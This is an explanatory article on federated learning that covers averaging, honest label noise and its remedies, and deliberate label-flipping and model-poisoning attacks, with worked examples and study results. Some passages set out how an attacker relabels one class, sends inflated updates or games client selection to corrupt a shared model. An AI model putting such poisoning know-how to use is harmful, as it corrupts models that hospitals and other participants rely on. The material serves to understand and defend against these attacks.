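# Misinformation and poisoned labels in federated learning and their effect on trust

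## How federated learning works and how false data enter it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many owners hold, without first collecting the data in one place. Each owner, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a coordinating server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type are good training data, and much of that data is private. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since adopted the method, often because law or confidentiality stops them from pooling their records.

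Federated learning shields participants' data from inspection, including checks for errors. If a hospital has mislabelled a thousand scans, or someone deliberately feeds false data to a thousand phones, the other participants have no direct way to find out.

A machine learning model uses a long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. In the most common kind of training, each example pairs an input, such as a scan, with a label, which is meant to be the right answer. The training program compares the model's prediction with the label and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. If the label is wrong, the program adjusts the parameters in the same way, which moves the model's predictions towards the wrong answer.

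### One training round

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a template that covers the standard algorithm and many of its relatives. In slightly different steps from theirs, it goes like this:

1. The server selects some of the participants, or clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, and a typical round takes between 50 and 5,000 phones out of a population of at least a million.
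2. The selected clients download the current shared model, the global model, along with a training program.
3. Each client trains on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest), moves the parameters a short step the other way, and goes on to the next batch, often passing through all its data several times.
4. Each client uploads its update, which is either the new parameters or the change in them. The server may stop waiting for slow clients once enough have reported.
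5. The server combines the updates into a new global model, and the next round begins.

A model for phones typically needs 500 to 10,000 such rounds, spread over one to ten days.

The combining step in the standard algorithm, federated averaging, is a weighted mean:

w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

Here wₖ(t+1) is the set of parameters that client k sends back after training in round t, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples across all clients in the round. The fraction nₖ/n is the weight given to client k's parameters.

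Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training on correct data would bring one model parameter to 2.0 at every client, while training on bad data would bring it to 5.0. If the smallest client has the bad data, the server computes 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 2.3. If the largest client has the bad data, the result is 3.8, which is six times as far from 2.0. The server also cannot count examples it does not hold, so in the plain algorithm it relies on each client to report its own number of examples, nₖ, truthfully.

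Averaging dilutes false data but does not remove them. McMahan and colleagues show that when every client takes one gradient step on all of its data, the weighted mean equals one gradient step on the pooled data. A wrong label then counts as much as it would in central training. This equality no longer holds when clients take many steps between uploads, and in principle the average of separately trained networks can be arbitrarily bad. In McMahan and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, the average of two networks worked well if both had started from the same parameters and badly otherwise. The download in step 2 gives all clients the same starting parameters.

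### Phones, institutions and data that differ

Federated learning has two main kinds, which Avent and colleagues call cross-device and cross-silo. The clients in cross-device learning are phones or other devices, up to ten billion of them, while those in cross-silo learning are organisations, typically 2 to 100. False data pose a somewhat different problem in each.

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android, currently uses cross-device federated learning. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that one Japanese language model went through 3,000 rounds of training in 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. That model was trained with an older system, in which the phones did the training themselves. In the newer system, phones encrypt their training examples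 and upload them to sealed-off processors on Google's servers, known as trusted execution environments, which decrypt them only for programs that Google has listed in a public log. Federated learning is commonly described as never letting data leave the device, but this is no longer true for all of Gboard, although Google still cannot read the data and phone owners can still opt out.

The Cancer AI Alliance, a cross-silo example, joins several American cancer centers. Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025) describes how each center trains a copy of the same model on its own patients' data and sends the adjusted settings to a central location. By March 2026 the alliance was trying out eight projects with de-identified clinical data from four centers, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four. Dana-Farber, another member, says the data for the initial projects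 cover over a million patients.

A cancer center is a named partner under contract that takes part in every round, so the other partners can build up a record of what its updates are usually like. A phone is close to anonymous and leaves little record by which to judge it. Cross-device systems generally cannot address a particular client, and Avent and colleagues assume that most clients will take part in a given task only once. In Google's older system, a phone contributed at most eight times in the first 5,000 rounds of training an English model.

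Clients' data are also heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). One user's typing does not represent everyone's, and heavy users hold far more data than light ones. The differences may lie in the labels, as when one hospital treats mostly one type of cancer, or in the inputs, as when two hospitals use different scanners. Most experiments have to create these differences artificially. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that few of the standard datasets come from real federations, so researchers divide the data among clients themselves, for example by giving each client only two of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. They add that MNIST is easy enough that a method can look better on it than on harder image collections. An attack's or defence's best results may therefore overstate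 how well it works if they come from MNIST.

Differences between clients' data make false data hard to spot. An honest client with unusual patients sends an update unlike the rest, and a client with wrong labels may do the same.

### Why the server cannot check a label

Checking a label requires the example and some independent evidence of the correct label. In the original design, the server has neither. A scan labelled "no tumour" stays in the hospital, and the server receives a list of parameters (about 1.7 million in the larger digit network that McMahan and colleagues used). The scan's tiny contribution to those parameters is mixed with the contributions of all the other scans. The clients cannot check one another's labels either. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on working systems, treats data inspection in cross-device federations as impossible.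 A hospital can audit its own records, but its partners have to trust the audit.

There is often no independent way to check the labels used to train a keyboard model. The label for "the next word" is whatever the user typed next, so a typo becomes a wrong label. Google's newer system does not solve this problem. A program inside the sealed processors could in principle examine the examples, but only if its code was in the public log before the upload, and its author must ensure that any released result is anonymous.

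The server can check for false data only indirectly, by testing the global model on its own examples and by comparing the clients' updates with each other. A drop in accuracy does not show which label, or even which client, caused it. Some federations also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the updates, so it cannot compare them.

### Five ways in

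False data can come from annotation errors, faulty sensors or records, biased sources, compromised devices and malicious members. The first three need not be deliberate. Annotators misread scans, and software that infers labels from behaviour can label an accidentally deleted photo as not worth keeping. A miscalibrated instrument or a mistyped diagnosis code makes a record false before anyone trains a model on it.

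A biased source can mislead a model even without false labels. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of poor people who avoid hospital because of the cost, which may lead a model to treat a serious illness as absent from their population. If the records list such a patient as healthy, that label is wrong, but if they omit him, the data will mislead even when every label is right.

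Compromised devices and malicious members introduce false data deliberately. Someone who takes over a phone needs access to the training data when they are used, so encrypting the stored files does not stop him. He may not need to know anything about the model, since relabelling examples is enough. Wei and colleagues point out that he can also exploit the selection step. If he keeps his devices plugged in and online when few honest ones are, the server will pick them disproportionately often.

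A malicious member, by contrast, joins legitimately and then cheats. This seems unlikely among institutions. *Back to the Drawing Board* argues that an attacker would have to break into a professionally run organisation, or persuade one to breach its contract, perhaps at the risk of prosecution. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) also rates organisations as harder to compromise than personal devices. These arguments about incentives seem sound, but they apply only to attackers. A hospital bound by a contract can still make honest mistakes, and it has a large weight in the average.

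If a careless annotator and a saboteur put the same wrong labels on the same examples, their clients send the same update, and the averaging formula treats both alike. But a saboteur can mislabel only one class of examples, so that the rest look normal, and can change tactics when a defence appears. Errors from a miscalibrated scanner don't adapt in this way, and the scanner's owner will probably welcome being told about the fault.

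### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

Deliberate attacks come in two forms. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data and lets the client train as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly.

In the three-client example above, data poisoning let the smallest client move its own parameter only as far as training on false examples would take it, to 5.0, which raised the global value from 2.0 to 2.3. With model poisoning, the client can skip training and send any number it likes. If it sends 32.0, the server computes 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 32.0 = 5.0, and a client with a tenth of the data has set the global parameter to the value it wanted. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) reports that research up to then had found model poisoning the more serious threat. But the attacker has to control the client's software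 as well as its data, and an update of 32.0 among values near 2.0 is easy to notice if anyone can inspect the individual updates. Data poisoning is harder to detect because the update comes from ordinary training.

### What "misinformation" means here

Misinformation usually means false information that circulates among people, but Wei and colleagues use the word for inaccurate or deliberately misleading data that a client brings into the training. In their 2025 handbook chapter, which circulated as a preprint in 2024, they warn that such data from "even a single client" can damage the integrity of the whole model and lead to false predictions.

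They offer neither an experiment nor a citation for that sentence, so it is best taken as a claim to be tested. It is true in a weak sense, since every client with a weight above zero moves the average a little. Whether one client can make the predictions noticeably worse surely depends on the federation. If four hospitals of equal size train together, each has a quarter of the weight. If 6,500 phones count equally, each has about 0.015%, and only in the rounds for which the server selects it. In the same chapter's experiments with defences, 5% or 10% of the clients attack, so the results are little evidence of what a lone attacker can do.

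Wei and colleagues also count a biased result as misinformation. This extends the term from what goes into the model to what comes out, and it includes cases where no client supplied anything false. A federation of city hospitals may have flawless records and still produce a model that serves rural patients badly. The remedies that the chapter lists for misinformation, including data filtering and reputation scores for clients, could make this problem worse if they screened out a lone rural hospital for being different. It seems better to use "false data" only for inaccurate or misleading training data from a client, and to treat an unfair result as a separate problem that false data sometimes cause.

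### Three meanings of trust

Researchers use "trust" loosely, and sometimes the word means a numerical score. In one defence that Wei and colleagues describe, the service provider trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives each client a trust score, which is lower the further the client's update points away from the provider's. A score like this sets the client's weight in the average. It measures agreement between two updates, so an honest client with rare data may well score badly.

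Other work treats trust as a property of the system, usually called trustworthiness. For Wei and colleagues, it includes ethics and the ability to limit misinformation, bias and the effects of skewed data. Thai, Phan and Thuraisingham, in *Handbook of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, which contains the chapter, stress privacy and the security of the model. Engineers can test at least part of a system's trustworthiness by attacking it and recording what happens.

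Trust in the ordinary sense is a person's willingness to rely on a model or to take part in training it. A doctor shows it by following a model's suggestion, and a hospital board shows it by signing up. A Gboard user who opts out may be withholding it. McMahan and colleagues conceded at the start that participants still need some trust in the server that runs the training. Evidence about this kind of trust has to come from what people say or do. A client's score or a system's resistance to attack cannot measure it, because people may willingly rely on a poisoned keyboard model, or refuse a sound one because they have heard that poisoning is possible.

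## Honest labelling mistakes

Researchers call wrong labels that nobody intended label noise. It is easy to calculate what a single one does to the gradient.

A classifier gives every class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gives the labelled class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the class scores is p − y, where p lists the model's probabilities and y has a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class.

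Suppose a model gives a scan the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for three diagnoses, and diagnosis 1 is right. With the correct label, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Training moves against the gradient, so the first score rises and the other two fall. If the annotator wrote down diagnosis 2 instead, the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), so training lowers the score for the right diagnosis and raises the score for a wrong one. This gradient is also almost three times as long, because the label contradicts the model's prediction.

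If ten clients with equal weights each take one step on a scan like this, nine with the correct label and one with the wrong label, the average gradient is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The model still moves towards the right diagnosis, but the first score rises only two-thirds as much as it would if all ten labels were correct. If training continued with these labels, the model's probabilities would settle at the mix of labels, 90% for diagnosis 1 and 10% for diagnosis 2. The model would be less sure than it should be but would still pick the right answer.

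The difference in gradient size between wrong and correct labels grows during training. Once the model gives diagnosis 1 a probability of 0.98, and 0.01 to each of the other two, a wrong label's gradient is more than fifty times as large as the correct one's. A small number of wrong labels can then supply much of the total gradient, since the model has little left to learn from the correctly labelled examples.

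### How often annotators disagree

Medical annotators disagree much more on some tasks than on others. For *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Data-Efficient DRIL Classification in OCT Images*, two doctors with over 23 years of practice checked 823 retinal scans for one type of damage and agreed on 96.7% of them. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three raters, ranging from a graduate student to a faculty surgeon, all agreed on only 47.2% of 1,018 images. If every image has one right answer, at least 1.6% of the annotators' labels in the retinal study and at least one in six in the bowel study were wrong. The true rates may be higher, because annotators can also agree on a wrong answer.

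Raw agreement can overstate how well annotators agree when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa and related measures correct for this, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce. The two retinal doctors reached 0.933. Three experts who annotated 3,131 ultrasound images for *Explainability of a Deep Learning Model for Mediastinal Lymph Node Station Classification* all agreed on 81.6% of them, but their kappa was only 0.529.

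All three teams settled their disagreements by discussion or majority vote before using the labels, but a hospital in a federation may have had only one reader per scan, or none. *OCT-FedSIR* (Gholami, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study of eye scans, notes that retinal labels often come from diagnosis codes and health records, which vary in quality.

Some errors come from what a client chooses to label. *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) deals with federations in which each client annotates only some of the diseases the shared model is meant to recognise. If a hospital never labels fractures and the training program treats a missing label as "no", every fracture in its data counts as a healthy bone, even if the hospital's labels for other diseases are perfect.

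### Three patterns of noise and a threshold

Researchers usually distinguish three patterns of label noise. In uniform noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With K classes and an error rate r, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − r and gets each wrong label with probability r/(K − 1).

In class-dependent noise, the likely mistakes depend on the true class, as when doctors confuse neighbouring grades of a disease. Two pathologists re-checked 1,555 tissue images for *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* and found that mislabelling was more frequent in three of the eight tissue types. In example-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake depends on the individual case, so a blurred or borderline scan is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one.

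Uniform noise is surprisingly harmless in theory. If there are K classes and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the true label remains the most common as long as the error rate r is below (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 0.9 for ten classes, 0.75 for four and 0.5 for two. With ten classes and an error rate of 80%, for example, 20% of cat pictures are still labelled "cat", while each of the nine wrong labels is applied to about 9%.

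*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that a classifier whose probability estimates become accurate with enough data still makes the best possible decisions up to this threshold. In simulations for *Label Noise* (2024), including one with a small network on MNIST, performance stayed close to the best possible until the threshold and then fell sharply.

Models tolerate fewer errors under the other patterns. If all the mistakes in a class go to the same wrong class, the true label stops being the most common one at an error rate of 50%, however many classes there are. With example-dependent noise, the true label must be the most likely one for each kind of case. If most annotators misread a rare form of a disease, a model will learn their misreading, even if the overall error rate is 1%.

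In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) compared uniform noise with two harsh forms of class-dependent noise. They divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) among 100 clients with 200 examples each, and ten clients took part in each round. In "random mislabelling", every example had the same chance of getting a random label. In "sequential mislabelling" of degree k, every example of class 1 became class 2, every example of class 2 became class 3, and so on up to class k. "Cyclic mislabelling" did the same except that class k became class 1.

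Sequential mislabelling did the most damage, and at degree 7 the model failed to learn. This is not very surprising, because if all clients relabel seven of the ten classes, a model that learns their labels perfectly will be right about only three classes in the test, or about 30% of the examples if the classes are equally common. No annotator gets every example of seven classes wrong, so we can learn little about ordinary carelessness from this result. This kind of mislabelling is more like a mistake in a file that maps codes to diagnoses, which could shift whole classes at once.

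### Why networks suffer well below the threshold

The theory assumes enough data for the true label to be the most common one among similar examples. Real datasets often contain only a few examples of a particular kind, each with one label, and a large network has enough parameters to fit a wrong label individually, which is called memorisation. Networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones, because the correct ones share patterns. Accuracy on new examples therefore often rises during a warm-up period and then declines.

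*FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of label noise in federated learning, found serious damage at noise rates far below the threshold. It tested 18 methods on five image datasets and one text dataset. Most tests had 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right), averaged over the last ten rounds.

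For uniform noise, each client had a different error rate, rising in equal steps from 0 for the first client to either 40% or 80% for the last. The average rates were about 20% and 40%, below the theoretical threshold of 90% for CIFAR-10. When the clients' data were moderately heterogeneous, plain federated averaging scored 73.4 on CIFAR-10 with the lower rates and 54.2 with the higher ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the score fell from 40.1 to 27.2. The drop was smaller on a text dataset with four classes, from 63.1 to 58.8. The main tables have no results for clean labels, so they don't show how much either level of noise lowered scores compared with no noise.

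Memorisation explains only part of this. When Jiang and colleagues gave all clients the same error rate and the same mix of classes, they saw the familiar warm-up and decline. When error rates differed between clients, the warm-up disappeared. Several remedies rely on this early phase, in which the model has learned mostly from correct labels. Hospitals that label their data differently are unlikely to have identical error rates.

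Wrong labels also changed how the model represents images internally. These representations normally vary in many directions, which helps keep the classes apart, but they varied in fewer as the number of wrong labels grew. Adding a penalty against this loss of variation raised the score of federated averaging from 73.4 to 75.7 under the milder uniform noise, so the loss seems to matter but is probably not the main problem.

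Human errors did much less harm than uniform noise at the same average rate. Jiang and colleagues used the worst version of a set of CIFAR-10 labels from paid online annotators, in which about 40% are wrong. At the same heterogeneity setting, federated averaging scored 83.4 with these labels and 54.2 with uniform noise that also averaged 40%. One likely reason is that the human mistakes were spread over all the clients, while the uniform noise left some clients with almost no errors and others with 80%. But human mistakes also differ in kind from uniform noise, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

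Federated averaging reached 69.3% accuracy on a million clothing pictures from shopping websites, about 39% of which were mislabelled because software took the labels from the surrounding text. The best of the other methods, RFL, reached 71.8%. But on CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, RFL never scored above 8%, while federated averaging scored between 20% and 46%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere.

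### Eye scans with mostly noisy clients

Gholami and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which 60% to 90% of the clients had corrupted labels. They divided each of three sets of retinal scans among simulated clients: a public set with four diagnoses (30 clients), one from Chicago with four grades of diabetic eye disease (20 clients), and one from Wake Forest that shows whether patients have a form of macular degeneration (5 clients). In the affected clients, they changed 30% to 90% of the labels, either uniformly or between related diagnoses. They repeated this at three levels of heterogeneity, for a total of 117 conditions.

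Federated averaging had a mean accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 91.8% when all labels were correct. This loss is averaged over mostly severe conditions, and the individual results are more informative. The table shows federated averaging on the public dataset with uniform noise in 27 of the 30 clients and the mildest heterogeneity. With clean labels, its accuracy was 99.6%.

| Wrong labels in each noisy client | Accuracy |
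|---|---|
| 30% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 92.9% |
| 60% | 89.4% |
| 70% | 77.9% |
| 80% | 22.0% |
| 90% | 20.6% |

The collapse comes between noise levels of 70% and 80%, on either side of the 75% threshold for four classes. Three of the 30 clients had clean labels, so if the clients were of similar size, only about 72% of all labels were wrong at the 80% level, and the true label was still narrowly the most common across the federation. But training is local, so each of the 27 noisy clients trained on data in which the true label was the least common, and the three clean clients could not make up for them.

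At the mild end, the model lost 4.4 points when more than a quarter of all labels were wrong. The disagreement among annotators suggests that many clinical datasets have fewer errors than this, though some may have as many. Still, losing even a few points can matter in medicine. Gholami and colleagues cite an estimate that a classifier of such scans needs about four times as much training data to make up for 10% label noise, and about fourteen times as much for 20%.

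### Remedies, and the rare cases they endanger

Most remedies rely on the fact that wrong labels tend to produce a high loss. In the example with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the correct label has a loss of 0.36 and the wrong one 1.61. A program can compare these losses without knowing which label is correct.

Small-loss selection discards the examples with the highest losses. A well-known version, Co-teaching, works as follows:

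1. Each client trains two networks that began with different parameters.
2. For every batch, each network ranks the examples by their loss and keeps those with the lowest, for example the best 80%.
3. Each network then trains on the examples that the other one selected. As the networks make different mistakes, neither simply confirms its own.

The client has to do about twice as much computation and guess what share of its labels is wrong. A more basic problem is that small-loss selection can throw out correct labels for rare cases. Suppose another scan gets the same probabilities, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but shows diagnosis 3, a rare disease that the model has seldom seen. Its correct label has a loss of 2.30, higher than the mislabelled scan's, so small-loss selection will throw out the rare case first.

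Label correction keeps the examples and replaces suspicious labels. Gholami and colleagues' method builds on *FedSIR* (2026), by several of the same researchers, and compares features, the lists of numbers by which a network represents an image just before it classifies it:

1. Each client trains briefly on its own data and finds the main direction of the features for each labelled class. Wrong labels mix the classes, so their main directions become more alike.
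2. Clients send summaries of these similarities to the server, which sorts the clients into a clean and a noisy group.
3. The clean clients provide reference directions for every class: a main one, along which typical examples lie, and several minor ones, along which they vary little.
4. For each example in a noisy client, one test picks the class whose main direction fits best, and another picks the class whose minor directions fit least. If both tests pick the same class, that class becomes the training label. If they disagree, the old label stays.

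This recovered 77.2% of the wrong labels and spoiled 3.5% of the correct ones. With all its components, the method achieved a mean accuracy of 86.7%, and leaving out the relabelling cost 7.3 points. Simply excluding the noisy clients gave only 77.4%, so their data were usually worth keeping. (An exception was the public dataset with the most heterogeneous clients and severe class-dependent noise, where exclusion did better.)

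Correction helps only if enough labels were wrong to begin with. If 600 out of 1,000 are wrong, these rates would leave about 150 errors. If only 20 are wrong, the method would repair 15 of them but spoil 34 correct labels, leaving 39 errors instead of 20. Correction breaks even when about 4% of the labels are wrong. This calculation assumes that the rates carry over from heavy noise to light noise, which nobody has shown. Still, it suggests that a hospital with careful annotators should be wary of automatic correction, especially because the spoiled labels may well be those of unusual patients.

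The method also has to identify which clients are clean. It sorted them perfectly in every condition, whereas the original *FedSIR* procedure put some noisy clients in the clean group, particularly under class-dependent noise. The researchers warn against expecting perfect sorting in practice, since they created the two groups themselves. Real hospitals will probably all have some labelling errors, with no gap between clean and noisy ones.

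Down-weighting leaves the labels alone and reduces a suspicious client's influence on the average. FedNoRo, one such method, looks at each client's losses and uses a statistical model to divide the clients into two groups. As *One Round Is All You Need* describes it, the server then gives the high-noise group less weight. Gholami and colleagues include a variant based on the distance between models:

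weight of client k ∝ nₖ · exp(−dₖ)

Here nₖ is the client's number of examples and dₖ is the distance from its parameters to those of the nearest client judged clean, scaled so that the largest distance is 1. A clean client has a distance of 0 and keeps its full weight, while the most distant noisy client keeps 37% of its weight. The server then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Leaving this step out lowered the score by only 0.5 points.

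Some methods combine these ideas. FedELC adds label correction to FedNoRo. According to *FedCova* (2026), FedCorr first sorts the clients, then sorts the noisy clients' examples by their loss. *FedCova* argues that such methods still train the model to reproduce labels that may be wrong, and changes the loss function instead.

Results from Jiang and colleagues show how uneven the benefits are. These are F1 scores with moderately heterogeneous clients:

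| Dataset and errors | Federated averaging | Co-teaching | FedNoRo | FedELC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform, 0–40% | 73.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, 0–80% | 54.2 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| CIFAR-10, human | 83.4 | 76.6 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform, 0–40% | 40.1 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform, 0–80% | 27.2 | 30.7 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 56.7 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 53.0 |

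The remedies help most when some clients are very noisy. With human errors, they help little on CIFAR-10, and all three do worse than plain federated averaging on CIFAR-100. However, FedNoRo and FedELC do much better than federated averaging on both datasets when each client has only a few of the classes. Robust aggregation rules, which were designed to resist attackers, mostly did no better than federated averaging against honest errors. FedELC did less well on the eye scans, where its mean accuracy of 59.4% was below that of federated averaging.

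A client with rare data, like a rare scan, can be mistaken for a mislabelled one. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *FedPCA* that the model has a high loss on both kinds of client, on the first because it has learned too little about that kind of data and on the second because the labels are wrong. Methods meant to be fair give clients with high losses more weight, which amplifies wrong labels, while methods meant to be robust give them less, which neglects rare data.

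In one test, 20 clients held images of skin diseases. Four had artificially grainy images, to represent rare data, and two had only wrong labels. The researchers measured accuracy on whichever type of image, normal or grainy, the model handled worse. Federated averaging reached 37.8%, and a fairness method called FedGA reached 48.0%. Adding FedCorr to FedGA to deal with the wrong labels reduced accuracy to 22.7%, so the correction was worse than leaving the labels untreated. Noise correction can also help a fairness method. On CIFAR-10, adding FedNoRo to a different fairness method raised the corresponding figure from 69.1% to 76.5%.

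Wu and colleagues' method, FedPCA, also measures how well a client's images fall into separate clusters, which requires no labels. When the loss is high, the data are probably just difficult if the images separate poorly, but the labels are suspect if they separate well. FedPCA scored 54.4% on the skin images, the best result in the comparison. The approach is sensible, but cluster separation is a crude measure of rarity. A rare disease might form a neat cluster that the model confidently classifies as a common one, and a client with correct labels for that disease could then look mislabelled.

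Tsai and colleagues had the same problem with a score based on how well each client's model does on the server's test data. Both mislabelling and a shortage of classes lowered the score, but excluding clients with heavy sequential mislabelling made the global model more accurate, while excluding clients with few classes made it less accurate. They chose to favour high-scoring clients whenever scores varied widely, and acknowledge that this may be wrong if the low scorers are merely unusual.

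The owner of the data, unlike the server, can ask a second person to look at the images. *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach* compared a model trained only on images whose labels gastroenterologists in training agreed on with models trained on individual annotators' labels. The first model had fewer training images but scored 87.1 on F1, against 84.8 for the best of the others. A hospital can compare its annotators' labels without revealing anything to its partners. But the images on which annotators disagree are likely to include the difficult and unusual ones, so it would be better to have a specialist decide their labels than to leave them out.

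## Deliberately flipped labels

An attacker can deliberately introduce the same labeling errors as a careless annotator, but all in one direction. In label flipping, he chooses a source class and a target class, then changes every source label to the target label on the clients he controls. If the source is "dog" and the target is "cat", his clients label every dog as a cat and leave all other labels alone. He wants a global model that classifies dogs as cats but otherwise works well.

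Each malicious client replaces every training example (x, y), where x is the image and y its label, with (x, y′):

y′ = t if y = s, and y′ = y otherwise

Here s is the source class and t is the target class. The images stay the same, and the client then trains normally, as in any data poisoning.

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, point out that the attacker does not need to know the model's design, its loss function or anything about other clients' data, because the training program on his own device turns the false labels into a harmful update. Relabelling also takes almost no time or battery power. He can gain control of clients by adding his own devices to the federation, taking over other people's, or bribing their owners.

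*GShield* (2025) defines the attack in the same way and distinguishes it from untargeted attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy. Flipped labels can also be used in untargeted attacks. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients change every label to the next of ten classes, and the last class to the first. This harms all the classes at once, so it is much easier to notice than a targeted attack.

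### The one-half threshold

Suppose attackers relabel a share q of all the source-class examples in the federation, without regard to what the images look like. For a given image, let pₛ be the probability that it belongs to the source class and pₜ the probability that it belongs to the target class. In the poisoned data, these probabilities become:

source: (1 − q) · pₛ

target: pₜ + q · pₛ

An ideal classifier has enough data to learn these probabilities exactly, and it always picks the most probable class. It switches from the source to the target once the second number exceeds the first, which happens when:

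q > (pₛ − pₜ) / (2pₛ)

An unmistakable dog has pₛ = 1 and pₜ = 0, so the classifier changes its answer only when q passes one half. Up to that point, the false labels only lower its confidence.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, give one formula for both this threshold and the 90% threshold for uniform noise in ten classes. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over k classes, the threshold is k/(k + 1), so an attacker who puts all the false labels in one class needs far fewer of them. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves the general rule behind these thresholds, which is that wrong labels leave the ideal classifier unchanged if and only if the most likely class stays the same for every input.

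Ambiguous images are misclassified at much lower flip rates. Take a blurry picture that is a dog with probability 0.55 and a cat with probability 0.45. If attackers relabel 10% of all dogs as cats, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 and that of "cat" rises to 0.505, so the classifier predicts "cat". *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same rule for two classes. The threshold for this picture is about 9%. For a clearer picture, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 37.5%. If two classes overlap a lot, recall will decline gradually as q grows, long before q reaches one half.

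Like honest errors, flipped labels do more damage if they cluster on images of one kind. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial points in ten overlapping groups and tried several patterns of wrong labels. The most harmful pattern mislabeled points far from the boundary between classes, and accuracy dropped markedly when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. An attacker in a federation would find this pattern harder to arrange, since he can relabel only the examples on his own clients.

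### A test with circles and donuts

Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which flipped labels had little effect on federated learning because averaging diluted them. Given the threshold, we would expect this result if attackers hold only a small share of the source class. A recent experiment varied that share.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) is a tutorial from a Greek company that sells federated learning software. It started with a network that already recognised ten kinds of sketches with 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients with heterogeneous data then trained the network's last layer for another 50 rounds, with all ten taking part in every round. The malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts.

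| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Test circles mistaken for donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Five malicious clients did no damage, while a different group of three did some because they happened to hold most of the circles. When data differs across clients, the number of malicious clients is a poor guide to the danger. A hospital that treats most patients with a rare disease could flip more than half of that disease's labels by itself.

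These results fit the one-half threshold but don't test it closely, because no setting fell between 21% and 64% and each was run only once. Only 12.6% of the test circles changed class when almost two-thirds of the circles had false labels, which is odd because an ideal classifier would get nearly all of them wrong. One reason is that the attack's effect was still growing when training stopped. The network could also already recognise circles well at the start, and 403 of the 500 test circles had been part of its original training data. Finally, the clients' sketches were especially hard for the original network to classify, so relabelling them probably did little to change how it classified typical circles.

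### The luck of the draw

When the server selects only some of the clients for a round, the attackers' share varies with the draw. Suppose that 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks 5 at random. On average it picks one malicious client, but sometimes it picks three or more. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the probability of this is:

[C(10,3) · C(40,2) + C(10,4) · C(40,1) + C(10,5)] / C(50,5) = 102,252 / 2,118,760 ≈ 4.8%

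The attackers would have a majority in about ten of 200 rounds. If all clients have similar data, more than half of the dogs in those rounds would be labelled "cat", compared with 20% across the whole federation.

This effect depends on drawing very few clients. If the server drew 100 from a large population in which 20% were malicious, the attackers would almost never have a majority. Luck therefore plays a larger role in experiments with five clients per round than in systems that draw thousands of phones.

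### What flipping did to photographs and clothes

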